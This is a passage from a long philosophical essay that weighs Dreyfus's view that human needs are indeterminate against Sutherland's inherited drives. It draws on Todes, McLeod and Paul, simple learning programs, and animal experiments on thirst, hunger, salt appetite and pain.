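Dreyfus's clearest example is falling in love. A man does not need a particular woman before he meets her, but once he has found the relationship gratifying, he needs her specifically and has to see his earlier life as lacking her. Everything else in his life takes on a new meaning. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard called such a change a leap. Nobody could have predicted it from the man's earlier concerns, but afterwards he cannot imagine it having gone otherwise.

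Dreyfus called the general need that comes before such a discovery *indeterminate*, meaning that there is not yet a fact about what would satisfy it. This is a stronger claim than saying that the man did not know what he needed. A woman with a rash may have to try four creams before one works, but there was already a fact about which cream would work. If all needs are like that, people could have a genetic table of needs and be unable to read it. Dreyfus's conclusion therefore requires needs to be indeterminate, but restlessness and searching are poor evidence for this because they would look the same if people just didn't know what they needed.

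### Thirst and a painful knee

Bodily discomforts differ from one another before anything relieves them. Thirst, hunger and a full bladder all feel different. When Betley and colleagues activated thirst cells in mice, the mice did not confuse thirst with hunger, but they had been eating and drinking for weeks and may have learned what each feeling was for.

Dreyfus could accept that the feelings differ. A newborn animal could feel the difference between hunger and thirst without knowing what to do about either, just as a visitor to a building may hear the difference between two unfamiliar alarms without knowing which one means fire. But then "restlessness" is a misleading description. If an animal inherits several distinct discomforts, each relieved by a different thing, it starts life with something quite like a table of needs. The discomforts are already listed, and the animal learns from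 experience what relieves each one.

Some feelings reveal much less about what a person needs than thirst does. The British philosopher Stephen McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, compares thirst with a recurring pain in the knee. With a little reasoning, a thirsty person can tell that she needs a drink, though not any particular drink. A person with knee pain can tell from the pain only that something is wrong with her knee. Without medical knowledge, she cannot tell whether she needs a painkiller, exercises or surgery.

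The knee case closely fits Dreyfus's description of not knowing what one needs, but it is a bad example of an indeterminate need. If the woman has torn a cartilage that only surgery can repair, she needs surgery even if no one has examined her yet. A feeling can therefore be vague even when the need behind it is specific.

### A test nobody can state

Dreyfus contrasted gratification with an "objective, determinate criterion". But some things gratify a person and others do not, and whatever makes the difference works as a criterion even if she cannot describe it. Someone trying to remember a surname cannot say beforehand what it is, but she may reject Thompson and Johnson at once and then recognise Tomlinson with relief.

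Dreyfus discussed a similar problem in a note about creativity. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, had written that a program needs at least some way of recognizing a satisfactory solution when one appears. Dreyfus replied that an artist has no such criterion. She invents the problem and the solution as she goes, and critics may later use her work to set standards of success. He could not imagine a program doing the same.

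Minsky asked only for a way to recognise a solution, which does not have to be a description that anyone could write down. A painter who repaints a corner four times and leaves the fifth version alone has recognised a solution. Her standards may well have changed as she painted, and seeing the fourth version may have changed what she wanted from the fifth. Dreyfus was probably right that no fixed criterion guided her throughout, but she still had some way of judging each version when she looked at it.

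If gratification is a built-in test, heredity could provide the test without a list of things that pass it. A rat can enjoy its first taste of sugar without inheriting any knowledge of sugar. Sutherland claimed only that heredity builds drives into the brain, and a drive could be a discomfort and a test for what relieves it. He could therefore agree that people have no genetic table of needs.

Dreyfus came close to accepting this in his final chapter. He wrote that children begin with certain fixed responses, because otherwise learning could never start, but that they outgrow or override them as they mature. He left open whether a "child computer" could start the same way and learn to be intelligent. He thought the answer would depend on how much indeterminate needs contribute to learning.

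This moves much of Dreyfus's disagreement with Sutherland from infancy to adulthood. Dreyfus thought culture could change even instinctual needs, and pointed out that Christianity had made heroism suspect as a sign of pride and found goodness in the sacrifices of saints. People can override their drives for the sake of such ideals, but a saint who fasts still gets hungry and will die if she fasts too long.

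### Babies, vitamins and cigarettes

The idea that satisfaction makes a need specific is more convincing. An adoption agency might match a couple with any of several babies. Before the match, they do not need any particular baby. A year later no other baby would do, and losing this one would devastate them. If the agency had chosen differently, they would have become attached to a different child, so they were not just ignorant of which baby they needed. Their need for this child began with the relationship, much as Dreyfus said.

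However, Dreyfus made the claim about the first fulfilment of any need, and many needs are specific from the start. A child who gets too little vitamin D can develop rickets, a disease that softens the bones. Her body determines this need without any creative discovery, even if nobody has heard of the vitamin. Taking it brings no feeling of gratification that would reveal what she had been missing.

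People can also be wrong about what they wanted in the past, as Dreyfus's fourth step requires. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials the researchers secretly switched the photographs and handed over the one the person had rejected. People missed most of the switches, and many then explained why they had preferred the face in the photograph they now held. The choice was trivial, but the experiment shows that someone can sincerely describe a preference she never had. A man's belief that he had always needed his wife is therefore weak evidence that he did.

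His belief is also weak evidence for a creative discovery, because people can come to need harmful things in a similar way. A teenager does not need nicotine before his first cigarette. After a year of smoking, he becomes irritable and cannot concentrate without it, and he may feel that he has always needed cigarettes. Smoking may have turned a general need to relax into a need for nicotine. Dreyfus's description fits him about as well as it fits the man in love. But Dreyfus said that the man in love had made a discovery about himself, and most people would be reluctant to say the same of the smoker. To separate the two cases, Dreyfus would need a standard of what is good for a person that does not depend on what gratifies him.

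### McLeod on feeling a need

A child with rickets does not feel that she lacks vitamin D. McLeod argues that nobody ever feels a need, even when the need is for water. Other philosophers have written that people can feel their needs, but he found no arguments for this in their work. He thinks they confused needs with the feelings and desires that often accompany them.

One of his examples is Al, who feels thirsty because of a medicine he is taking. If Al feels thirsty, he is thirsty, just as a person who feels pain is in pain, but that does not mean he needs a drink. Another person may be short of water but have a stomach injury that makes drinking dangerous. She feels an urge to drink and may believe she needs to, although she needs to avoid drinking.

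Such mistakes would not by themselves prove that needs are never felt, because people also make mistakes about things they can see. McLeod says his argument does not depend on these mistakes. He thinks that to need something is to be unable to survive unharmed without it, and he compares this to the solubility of salt. Someone can watch a spoonful of salt dissolve, but she has to infer that salt is soluble. Gardeners likewise infer that roses need water from what happens to roses that go without it.

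On this account, thirst is a symptom of a need, much as a headache may be a symptom of an illness. People learn what they need by reasoning from symptoms or by believing someone who knows. A woman who often gets short of breath may know immediately that she needs oxygen, but only because she or her doctor worked out the connection earlier.

The philosopher D. W. Stampe held that someone who grows faint from lack of oxygen feels her need for it, even if she doesn't know what is wrong. McLeod would call the faintness a symptom. Their disagreement seems to be partly about words, because both accept that a lack of oxygen causes the feeling and that the feeling may not tell her what she lacks. Either description would fit Todes's account.

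McLeod's account of how people learn about their needs is a greater problem for Dreyfus. A doctor can correctly tell a patient who has never had dialysis, and feels no desire for it, that he needs it. The patient then knows about the need before it is met, so for needs in the strict sense, it is false that people can know what they need only once they have it.

Todes's account is more plausible if it is about desires rather than needs. A restless person may have no desire for any particular thing until something pleases her, and then desire exactly that. McLeod is inclined to think that people can feel desires, though he leaves the question open, so he has no objection to this version.

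But if the account is about desires, it does not support Dreyfus's conclusion about needs. A baby could be born with no specific desires and still have many specific needs, and drives that push her to meet them. Even Hull, one of the strongest believers in drives, thought that a rat comes to favour one arm of a maze only after finding food there, which is close to creative discovery.

### Paul on becoming a different person

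The American philosopher L. A. Paul has examined in more detail the kind of change Dreyfus described. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she distinguishes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way from those that change what they care about. Tasting durian, a strong-smelling Asian fruit, can be the first kind, because nobody knows what it tastes like without trying it. Paul argues that having a first child can be both, and that this makes it very hard to decide rationally whether to have one.

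Suppose a woman values her present free time at 8 and guesses that life with a child would be worth 3. If she had a child, she would come to value life with the child at 9 and her old free time at 4. She should remain childless according to her present values but have the child according to her later ones. She cannot settle the matter by imagining parenthood more carefully, because she does not know what it would be like for her. Paul suggests that she could instead ask whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences would be.

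Paul also imagines someone who could become a vampire. His friends who have done it all recommend it and say he cannot understand how good it is until he tries it. But they are vampires now, so their enthusiasm may show only that vampires like being vampires. The same doubt applies to the man in love, who is glad to have met his wife but is judging by preferences that the relationship gave him.

On Paul's account, a woman can have one definite set of preferences before she has a child and another afterwards, without any indeterminate need that slowly becomes specific. This explains the change more simply. Dreyfus could answer that it does not explain why only some experiences change people in this way. But a general capacity to become attached to other people would explain that, and a person can have this capacity without needing anyone in particular.

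Paul's examples also differ from Dreyfus's in what the person knows. The woman considering a child knows what she might choose, but not what it would be like or how much she would come to value it, whereas Dreyfus's restless person does not even know what to look for. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman replied to Paul that other people's testimony can give someone good reason to expect she would be glad to have a child. If Harman is right, a person may know roughly what will satisfy her without knowing how it will feel, and the restless person could likewise get help from a friend who knows them well.

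### Determinate states

Dreyfus also argued that a programmer could not write down the needs that give human life its changing significance, because these needs are indeterminate and a digital machine exists only as a series of determinate states. Each switch is either on or off, so a list of ones and zeros completely describes the machine at any moment.

This confuses the state of a machine with what that state represents. A weather forecast of a 60 per cent chance of rain consists of definite marks on paper, but it describes the weather as uncertain. A computer can likewise store a definite number for the probability of each of several possible goals, even though the goal is not yet settled.

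Two passages elsewhere in Dreyfus's book also make the argument look weak. In one, he quoted Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, as saying that strictly speaking no machine has only discrete states. Everything moves continuously, and it is a "convenient fiction" that a switch must be definitely on or definitely off. Whether a machine is determinate in this sense therefore depends partly on how people choose to describe it.

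In a note, Dreyfus also accepted that a computer could simulate physical processes in the brain by solving the equations that describe the forces involved. He called this an indirect way of simulating human behaviour, as opposed to programming it directly. If a person's brain produces indeterminate needs, a good enough simulation of the brain should reproduce the behaviour that goes with them, even though the computer passes only through determinate states. At most, then, his argument shows that programmers cannot write human needs into a machine directly.

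### Three options and a score

A very simple program can acquire a specific goal by trying things. Suppose it starts with no preference among three options. It tries each one once and receives a satisfaction score of 0.1 for the first, 0.2 for the second and 0.9 for the third.

After each trial, the program calculates how often it would choose each option if it stopped searching. It multiplies each score by 10, raises *e* (about 2.718) to that power, and divides the result by the total for all three options. An untried option counts as 0.

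| Options tried so far | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| First | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| First and second | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| All three | 0.03% | 0.09% | 99.9% |

Before the third trial, the program has only a 9 per cent chance of choosing the third option. Afterwards it chooses that option almost every time, so an observer could reasonably say that it has gained a goal. Every number in the table is definite, including the three equal numbers in the first row, which represent no preference.

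Dreyfus could fairly reply that this program only lacked information. The rule that gave the third option 0.9 was there from the start, just as there was already a fact about which cream would cure the rash.

A small change to the program answers this reply. Suppose all three options would give 0.6 at first, but whichever one the program tries first gives 0.9 from then on, and the other two drop to 0.2. If the first choice is random, nothing in the program favours any option beforehand, but afterwards only one will do. This is roughly what happened to the couple who adopted a baby. The programmer could also add a line that alters the program's records to show that it had always preferred that option. The program would then go through most of the steps in Todes's account, although presumably without feeling restless or gratified.

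### How love changes what matters

Dreyfus's best answer is that the program's new goal does not change what is significant to it. It ends with the same three options it started with, and only their scores differ. A man who falls in love does more than give one woman a higher score. Things that were on no list of options before he met her take on a new significance. A town he had never thought about matters because she grew up there, a cancelled train can ruin his week, and a job abroad loses its appeal.

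Dreyfus compared this with scientific revolutions as Thomas Kuhn described them. Before Galileo, scientists saw a stone swinging on a string as a falling object being held back, so they asked how long it took to come to rest. After Galileo, they saw a pendulum and timed each swing. The change affected which facts they thought worth collecting, as well as what they thought about them.

This is a good objection to the program with three options, but not to all programs. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) describes neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections and do not need to be given rules about which features matter. A network that is also rewarded for finding a particular person can learn to respond to train times or street names that help it predict where she will be. These details begin to affect its behaviour even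 though the reward is still a single number.

The rule for giving the reward usually stays the same while such a network learns. Dreyfus might say that humans differ, because love changes what the man finds gratifying as well as how he looks for it. That may be true, but the man may instead have always enjoyed affection, and become interested in train times because he found someone who gives it to him. Dreyfus's description of how life looks to a man in love fits both explanations.

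### Dreyfus's later position

By 1992 Dreyfus no longer claimed to have shown that AI was impossible. In the introduction to the new edition of his book, he wrote that the attempt to produce general intelligence from facts and rules had failed, but that nobody had proved it could not succeed. This is hard to reconcile with his argument from determinate states, which was supposed to show why it could not succeed in principle. He also welcomed neural networks, although researchers usually simulate them on digital computers.

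Dreyfus's main objection was now to how much a programmer would have to put into words. People get through everyday life using practical skills and their interests, feelings, motivations and bodily capacities. A programmer working with facts and rules would have to turn all of this into a huge system of beliefs, which Dreyfus thought was hopeless.

*Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) examined researchers who tried to do without such a system. One of them, Rodney Brooks, built robots that responded directly to their surroundings instead of consulting an internal model of the world. Dreyfus called this an important advance but objected that the robots responded only to fixed features and could not cope when the significance of those features changed.

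Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi responded to whichever block currently had a certain role, such as being close enough to kick, and did not keep track of each block as a separate object. Dreyfus thought this captured something real about how people use things, because a person leaving a room usually goes out without thinking about the door. But a rule determined what Pengi would do, and it learned nothing from playing, so what counted as relevant never changed.

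Dreyfus thought that people experience what they do as making a situation better or worse, and that this changes how the next situation looks to them. Someone who knows her way around a city, for example, can see which way to go because past experience has changed how the streets look to her. This resembles Todes's account of gratification, in which a person can also tell that things are getting better without knowing in advance what would be best. It also resembles learning from rewards more than Dreyfus acknowledged.

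Dreyfus found most promise in the approach of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had studied how rabbits recognise smells. In Freeman's model, a hungry rabbit sniffs around for food, and the connections in its brain change according to how well what it finds satisfies its need. The need therefore helps determine which smells become significant to the rabbit. A computer can simulate these changes, and Dreyfus did not repeat his old objection that a computer's states would be too determinate.

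Dreyfus still thought that a model of the brain would not be enough. He concluded that for things to matter to a program as they do to people, it would also need a model of a body very much like a human one, with human needs, desires, pleasures and pains. He saw no realistic prospect of anyone building such a model. But his objection concerns how much detail the model would need, and it applies only to a machine that has to find the same things significant as people do. Sutherland could have accepted the objection, because his claim was not about such machines.

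## What young animals know of hunger, thirst and pain

If animals learn what they need only when something satisfies them, a rat that has never relieved its thirst should not look for water. Experimenters can't test this on adult rats, which have eaten and drunk thousands of times, but they can control everything a young animal has ever swallowed. Such experiments also test Sutherland's claim that heredity builds drives into the brain, but we first have to say what a drive consists of.

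### Three parts of a drive

Thirst involves at least three abilities: detecting that the body is short of water, swallowing water that is already in the mouth, and finding water and going to it when there is none. An animal could inherit some of these and learn the others, even though adults combine them so smoothly that they look like one ability. Pain similarly involves detecting an injury, pulling away by reflex, and avoiding whatever caused it.

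The psychologist W. G. Hall and his colleagues at Duke University studied how rats develop the abilities to swallow and to seek water. A grant summary from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1998) reports that rodents can lick, lap and swallow from birth, and that their bodily state soon affects how much they swallow. Hall's laboratory had found that they begin to seek water much later, and only through experience.

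### Thirsty rats that ignore water

A two-day-old rat swallows more of the water an experimenter drips into its mouth when it is dehydrated, according to Myers and Hall (2001) in *Effects of prior experience with dehydration and water on the time course of drinking in young rats*. So rats can detect dehydration and respond to it almost from birth. But a dehydrated rat that has just been weaned does not go to water.

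*The Acquisition of an Appetite* (Hall, Arnold and Myers, 2000) showed that young rats don't seek water when dehydrated because they lack experience. Young rats kept from becoming dehydrated were slower to develop the habit of seeking water. But a young rat could learn to seek water when dehydrated after experiencing dehydration and water together just once.

Myers and Hall then found that the experience changed how rats drank later only if the rats had started drinking for themselves while dehydrated. Dehydration alone had no effect, and neither did water alone. In a later test, the rats that had drunk while dehydrated took a larger share of their water early on, but did not drink more in total. They had apparently learned to start drinking sooner, but still needed the same amount. Rats normally get this experience after weaning, when they begin to eat dry food.

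In 2002 Mark Changizi, Hall and a colleague reported something similar for food. Young rats did not respond appropriately to going without food until they had found and eaten food in that state, according to *The development of interoceptive hunger signals* (Stevenson, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023). *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) describes an older study in which young rats ate much less than they needed after their first experience of food deprivation, but quickly learned to eat more.

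This is probably about as close as a rat can come to Todes's creative discovery. A dehydrated rat does not at first head anywhere in particular, but after one drink it has a goal. Its need, however, was specific all along, because only water would have helped. These experiments therefore support Todes's account as a claim about desires, but not as a claim about needs.

They also show why Sutherland should not have written "drives or goals" as if the two were the same. A rat inherits a way of detecting dehydration and a reflex that responds to it, which is a large part of a drive, but it does not seem to inherit the goal of getting to water. Hull assumed that inborn responses help to end a need. For a young rat's thirst, this is true mainly when the water is already in its mouth.

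### From milk to solid food

A newborn rat does not have to look for food, because its mother supplies milk, and it has little control over how much it drinks. A young pup normally stops because the milk runs out. *Evolution and Development of Dual Ingestion Systems in Mammals* (2012) describes an experiment in which Hall and a colleague delivered milk through a tube into the mouths of pups attached to the nipple. Pups aged ten days or younger did not drink less as they filled up, but by 15 days they did. In another study, ten-day-old pups drank less from their mother after being given water, but not after being given milk.

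In *Effects of hydrational state on ingestion in infant rats*, six-day-old pups that had gone without milk drank less if researchers first gave them either milk or salt water. At 15 days, only milk had this effect. The younger pups seem to have drunk mainly because they were dehydrated, so they needed the energy in the milk before they had much of a drive to eat. *Thirst-induced anorexias and the ontogeny of thirst in the rat* reports that thirst caused by activating a hormone system in the brain becomes specific to water only after 16 days of age.

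These results give some support to Dreyfus's description of an early need as a vague restlessness. Hunger and thirst are clearly different in adults, but they may not be fully separate in a rat's first week. However, they separate while the pups are still living mostly on milk, so the cause may be the brain maturing rather than the pups discovering what satisfies each need.

Recent brain research also shows that hunger develops slowly. The AGRP neurons that make adult mice eat form early, mostly on the 11th or 12th day after conception, according to *Developmental programming of hypothalamic melanocortin circuits* (2022). But the hormones that control adult appetite have little effect on eating at first. *Development of the Hypothalamic Melanocortin System* (2013) reports that extra leptin, which reduces appetite in adults, does not significantly reduce how much young rodents eat until after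 weaning. Ghrelin, which makes adults hungry, does not make pups drink more milk in their first two or three weeks. Some brain cells respond to these hormones by the tenth day after birth, so the delay probably lies further along the circuit. Some of the AGRP neurons' connections to other brain regions do not form until a week after birth.

Adult mice stop eating and starve if researchers destroy these neurons, but destroying them in newborn mice has very little effect on feeding, according to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* (2017). Other cells presumably take over. Heredity may therefore make it very likely that a mouse will develop hunger without determining which cells will produce it.

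None of this shows that the mice learn to be hungry, because a trait can appear long after birth without being learned, as adult teeth do. To find out whether a late ability depends on learning, researchers have to change an animal's experience and see whether the ability still develops, as Hall's group did with thirst.

### Chicks that peck before they are hungry

A chick has to feed itself soon after it hatches, but it can live for the first few days on what is left of its yolk. It starts pecking within a few hours. *Structure and development of behavior systems* (Hogan, 1994) reports that at first the chick pecks just as much whether or not it is short of food. Hunger begins to affect its pecking at about three days. Hogan found that this depends on experience as well as age, because the chick must have pecked at something and then swallowed it. He concluded that the chick has to learn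 that pecking puts things in its stomach.

A chick also has to learn what to peck. Hale and Green (1988), in *Effects of early ingestional experiences on the acquisition of appropriate food selection*, gave chicks a single session with either food or sand, then made some of them ill by injecting lithium chloride. These chicks pecked less afterwards, while chicks that had benefited from eating food pecked more, whether at food or sand. In a second experiment, chicks had three sessions with one food before a different food was followed by illness. They then pecked less at the second food but kept pecking at the first. The chicks seem to have learned whether pecking was worthwhile before they learned which foods were good.

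Dustbathing develops in a different order. Chickens clean their feathers by squatting in dust and tossing it over themselves. Hogan and his colleagues found that chicks living on a wire floor without dust develop nearly the same movements, in nearly the same sequence, as chicks living on sand. By eight days old, chicks bathe more the longer they have gone without dust, apparently without needing any particular experience. So unlike hunger, the urge to bathe controls a chick's behaviour without practice.

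Chicks have an urge to bathe from the start, but they have to learn where. In one experiment, researchers gave some chicks regular sessions on a skin covered in junglefowl feathers, and several came to prefer this to dust or sand. Their urge became specific through experience, much as Todes described. But dust removes excess grease, which feathers presumably do not, so these birds, like the teenager who takes up smoking, became attached to something that did not meet the need behind the urge.

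Sex, another drive on Sutherland's list, follows a similar pattern in junglefowl. Chicks a few days old sometimes mount a model of a crouching bird. At about two months, young males direct incomplete sexual behaviour at males and females equally often, and only sexual experience gradually limits that behaviour to females.

Hogan calls a behaviour *prefunctional* if it develops without practice at the job it eventually does. He prefers this word to "innate", which he thinks has too many meanings. Nerve cells in a cat's visual system form some connections before birth, using bursts of activity that arise inside the brain, and others after birth, using activity that comes from seeing. The same process strengthens connections in both cases, and Hogan argues that it makes no sense to call the resulting connection innate or learned. Sutherland could accept this if "built in" means only that a drive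 develops without practice.

### Rats short of a vitamin

Rats that are short of thiamine (vitamin B1) will often choose a food that contains it. The psychologists Paul Rozin and James Kalat argued in 1971 that this preference is mostly learned, rather than the result of an inherited hunger for thiamine. Rozin had noticed that deficient rats treat their usual food as if it tasted bad, and even spill it from the dish. They rush to eat any new food, at first even when the experimenters have put the thiamine in the old one. If a food makes them feel better, they keep eating it. Rozin and Kalat thought that rats learn to avoid a deficient diet much as they learn to avoid poison.

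The rat's experience closely fits Dreyfus's account. It feels unwell, tries things without knowing what will help, and settles on whatever brings relief. But it needed thiamine before it found any, just as a child with rickets needs vitamin D. A general inherited tendency to avoid foods that make it ill was enough, so the rat did not have to inherit a separate drive for thiamine.

### Salt

Rats respond differently to a shortage of sodium. *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) describes three experiments that the American psychologist Wolf used in 1969 to argue that salt appetite is innate.

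In the first, experimenters made rats deficient in sodium and offered them a salt solution for the first time. The rats began licking vigorously within seconds, even when the solution was so strong that rats normally avoid it. They licked sodium bicarbonate just as eagerly, but hardly touched potassium chloride or calcium chloride. They could not have learned that sodium would correct the deficiency, because they had never had one.

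Another experiment tested whether rats would work for salt. The rats had learned to press a bar for water. When they were short of sodium, the bar gave them a salt solution instead. Within ten minutes they were pressing much faster than rats with enough sodium, long before they could have drunk enough to make up the shortage.

In the third experiment, the taste was removed as well. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for water or for one of several salt solutions. The experimenters then made them deficient in sodium, gave them plenty of water, and disconnected the lever so that pressing it delivered nothing. Rats that had previously earned a sodium solution pressed two to three times more than those that had earned water or another salt. They had learned where to get sodium before they needed it, and they used this knowledge the first time they did.

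Spector points out that laboratory food contains salt, so these rats probably had some experience of its taste. But they had never tasted pure salt solutions or recovered from a deficiency by eating salt. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (2005), rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. When both compartments were empty, rats short of sodium preferred the one where they had drunk the salt solution, while other rats preferred the one where they had drunk water. Reversing which rats were deficient reversed their preferences.

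In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) made salt disgusting to 12 rats before making them need it. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came before a sugar solution, and another lever predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

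One night the researchers gave the rats injections that imitate a severe shortage of sodium, a state they had never been in before. The next day the salt lever came out without any salt. The rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times more than on any previous day. At that point, the salt solution had only ever tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase. When they received the salt, they licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste something pleasant. A few days later, when they had enough sodium again, they were much less interested in the lever.

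Robinson and Berridge explain this with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). Leaving out the value of later events, it says

attraction of a cue = learned value + log κ

where κ (kappa) represents the animal's present bodily state. If the rat is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value decides what the rat does. Suppose the learned value of the salt lever is −3. If the deficiency raises κ to 100, the natural logarithm is about 4.6 and the attraction becomes 1.6, so the rat approaches a lever that it used to avoid.

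The formula shows how a cue can become attractive without new learning, but it doesn't explain why this happened only with the salt lever. The rats didn't become keener on sugar, so κ must have risen only for salt. The obvious explanation is that rats inherit a connection between a shortage of sodium and the taste of sodium.

Sodium appetite is Sutherland's best evidence. A rat deficient in sodium for the first time wants salt before salt has ever relieved the deficiency, so Todes's account cannot be true of every drive. But the rats still had to learn that the lever predicted salt. Their inherited preference can also mislead them, because lithium chloride, the chemical that made Hale and Green's chicks ill, tastes almost exactly like table salt to rats. Rats seem to inherit an imperfect way of recognizing sodium by taste, but they have to learn where to find it.

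### What a drink is worth to a thirsty rat

When Wolf's rats were deficient in sodium, they pressed a lever for salt, though they had never had it in that state. Rats do not always do this for salt, and they seem not to do it for food or water. In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained rats that were full to press a lever for a new kind of food. He then made them hungry and let them press the lever without giving them any food. Hunger made them press more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry. He and Anthony Dickinson also found that rats trained to press when hungry pressed less when full only after they had eaten the food while full.

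Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, found the same with thirst. They first let some rats try a sweet drink when thirsty and others when not thirsty. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink when they had plenty of water. In the test, the lever gave no drink, and half of each group had gone 22.5 hours without water, which made four groups of seven rats. The thirsty rats that had tried the drink when thirsty pressed more than any other group. The thirsty rats that had only tried it when not thirsty pressed no more than rats with plenty of water.

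The drink was no less rewarding for these rats. When the lever worked again, both thirsty groups pressed it at a high rate. In a further experiment, each rat learned to press one lever for a sucrose drink and another for a starchy one. When thirsty, the rats favoured the lever for the drink they had previously tried while thirsty.

Hull's formula instead predicts that a rat will press more straight away, because a stronger drive multiplies an existing habit. Balleine and Dickinson thought that a rat presses according to how good it remembers the food or drink being, and that it has to learn that each is better when it is hungry or thirsty. The rats were adults that had been thirsty and drunk water before, so thirst was not new to them, but they still had to learn what a particular drink was worth to them when thirsty. This is fairly close to what Todes said about gratification.

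The salt experiments seem to conflict with this. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a cue that has regularly come before a taste can become attractive directly, whereas choosing an action depends more on remembering how good the result was. In their own experiment, the salt arrived whatever the rat did, so the lever was only a cue, but in Wolf's it was also something to press. A rat may therefore approach the right thing before it has learned that the thing is worth working for.

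### Dogs that did not avoid fire

In 1957 the psychologists Ronald Melzack and T. H. Scott reported on Scottish terriers that had grown up alone in closed cages, with very little chance to hurt themselves. According to *Neuropsychological Effects of Early Sensory Restriction*, by Melzack, Parchesky and colleagues, an experimenter held a burning match to the noses of ten of these dogs. Seven made no attempt to escape, apart from reflex movements, and three of those repeatedly put their noses back into the flame. The dogs also banged their heads on water pipes without any sign of pain, one of them more than 30 times in an hour.

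Melzack also used a toy car that shocked dogs on contact. In an early test, normally raised dogs learned to avoid the car after an average of two shocks. One isolated dog took about thirty. Another ran to a corner whenever the car moved and sat with its back to the car.

The dogs could detect injury to some extent, because they pulled back by reflex and a strong electric shock upset all of them. But most of them could not recognise what was hurting them and get away from it. The children in Pakistan had nearly the opposite problem, because they felt no pain but knew what ought to hurt.

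Melzack and colleagues suggested that the dogs were confused because everything outside their cages was new and seemed equally important, so a burning match did not stand out. They found some support for this in a vision test with two isolated beagles and three of their littermates. All five learned equally well to run towards a light. But the isolated dogs had much more trouble choosing between a white card and a black one, particularly after the experimenters switched which card led to food.

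Confusion cannot be the whole explanation, because some dogs also ignored injuries in their own cages, the only surroundings they knew. Several caught their hind paws in the wire floor and stayed trapped for up to five days. They ate little, but were otherwise alert and did not struggle until someone opened the door.

If Melzack's explanation is even partly right, it is a problem for Dreyfus's view that bodily needs make the relevant facts stand out. These dogs had bodies and a strong need to avoid burns, but still could not pick out the relevant fact. Needs may help an animal learn what is relevant, but they do not provide that knowledge by themselves.

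The experiment is less useful for showing that animals must learn to avoid pain. Isolation deprived these dogs of company, play and ordinary sights as well as minor injuries, and any of these losses could have caused the problem. Fox and Stelzner (1966) note in *Behavioural effects of differential early experience in the dog* that breeds also differ in how badly isolation affects them, so the terriers may have been unusually vulnerable. One normal beagle in the vision tests began to behave just like the isolated ones, although it had grown up on a farm.

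### From rats and chicks to babies

Even within one species, some drives depend more on learning than others. A rat needs experience to seek water but not to want salt. A chick needs practice to connect pecking with hunger but not to connect bathing with a lack of dust. We therefore cannot conclude from a rat's thirst that human thirst or hunger works the same way.

Some evidence suggests that people learn what hunger feels like. Stevenson and colleagues cite a study in which 40 per cent of people reported no feelings in the abdomen before a meal. Some people recognise hunger by tiredness, irritability or feeling cold. Stevenson and colleagues thought that children might learn from their parents which feelings mean hunger, so they asked 111 students and each student's main childhood carer to rate 43 possible signs of hunger. The average correlation between a student's answers and those of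 their own parent or carer was 0.42, compared with 0.34 for randomly matched pairs.

The difference is small, and genes shared by parents and children could explain it. Stevenson and colleagues also think thirst is different, because a dry mouth reliably signals that the body needs water. *Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities* (2024) goes further and argues that all the body's hunger signals get their meaning through learning and memory. If so, a baby's hunger would be much less specific than Sutherland's list suggests. But a baby can still cry and suck before it knows that food will help.

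Salt appetite may be inherited in humans too. In 1940 the paediatrician Lawson Wilkins and the psychobiologist Curt Richter described a three-year-old boy who ate salt by the spoonful and whose first words included "salt". His adrenal glands were damaged, so his body could not retain sodium. He died after a hospital put him on an ordinary diet, before anyone understood why he wanted so much salt. Nobody had taught him that he needed it. But he had discovered salt by licking it off crackers, and eating it may have made him feel better, so learning could explain his case almost as well as an inherited preference could.

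A baby also depends on others for food and water for much longer than a young rat or chick does. A rat has to find its own water soon after weaning, while a child can ask for a drink for years before getting one without help. Children can therefore learn much of what rats learn alone from adults who already know that food relieves hunger and water relieves thirst. To find out how much a child would know without those adults, researchers would have to control everything it ate, drank and felt from birth, as they did with the rats and dogs, and no one could justify doing that to a child.

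## Goals that no bodily drive specifies

A child wants many things that relieve neither hunger nor thirst. She may want to finish a jigsaw, see what is behind a locked door, or save up for a bicycle, and she cannot have inherited a drive for bicycles. Some of these goals began as a means to something else and outlasted it, some come from curiosity, and some are steps towards a further goal. Training can also leave a machine with preferences that its designers did not plan. But even when no drive specifies a goal, the person or machine that has it may have needed something built in to acquire it.

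### The banker who missed the sea

Many psychologists of the early twentieth century traced adult interests back to a few inborn motives. William McDougall thought the parental instinct motivated a mother's care for her children, an old man's philanthropy and a collector's enthusiasm for ornaments. Psychoanalysts gave sex a similar role. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, objected that each theorist had a different list and that none of the lists could account for the variety of things people want.

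Allport proposed that a motive can become independent of whatever first produced it, which he called *functional autonomy*. For example, a boy who goes to sea to earn a living later becomes a rich banker and still longs for the sea, though he no longer needs a sailor's wages. A woman who did not want her baby looks after him at first because she fears what the neighbours will say, but she comes to love him. Years later she stands by him even though he is a criminal who lives off her savings and the neighbours think her a fool.

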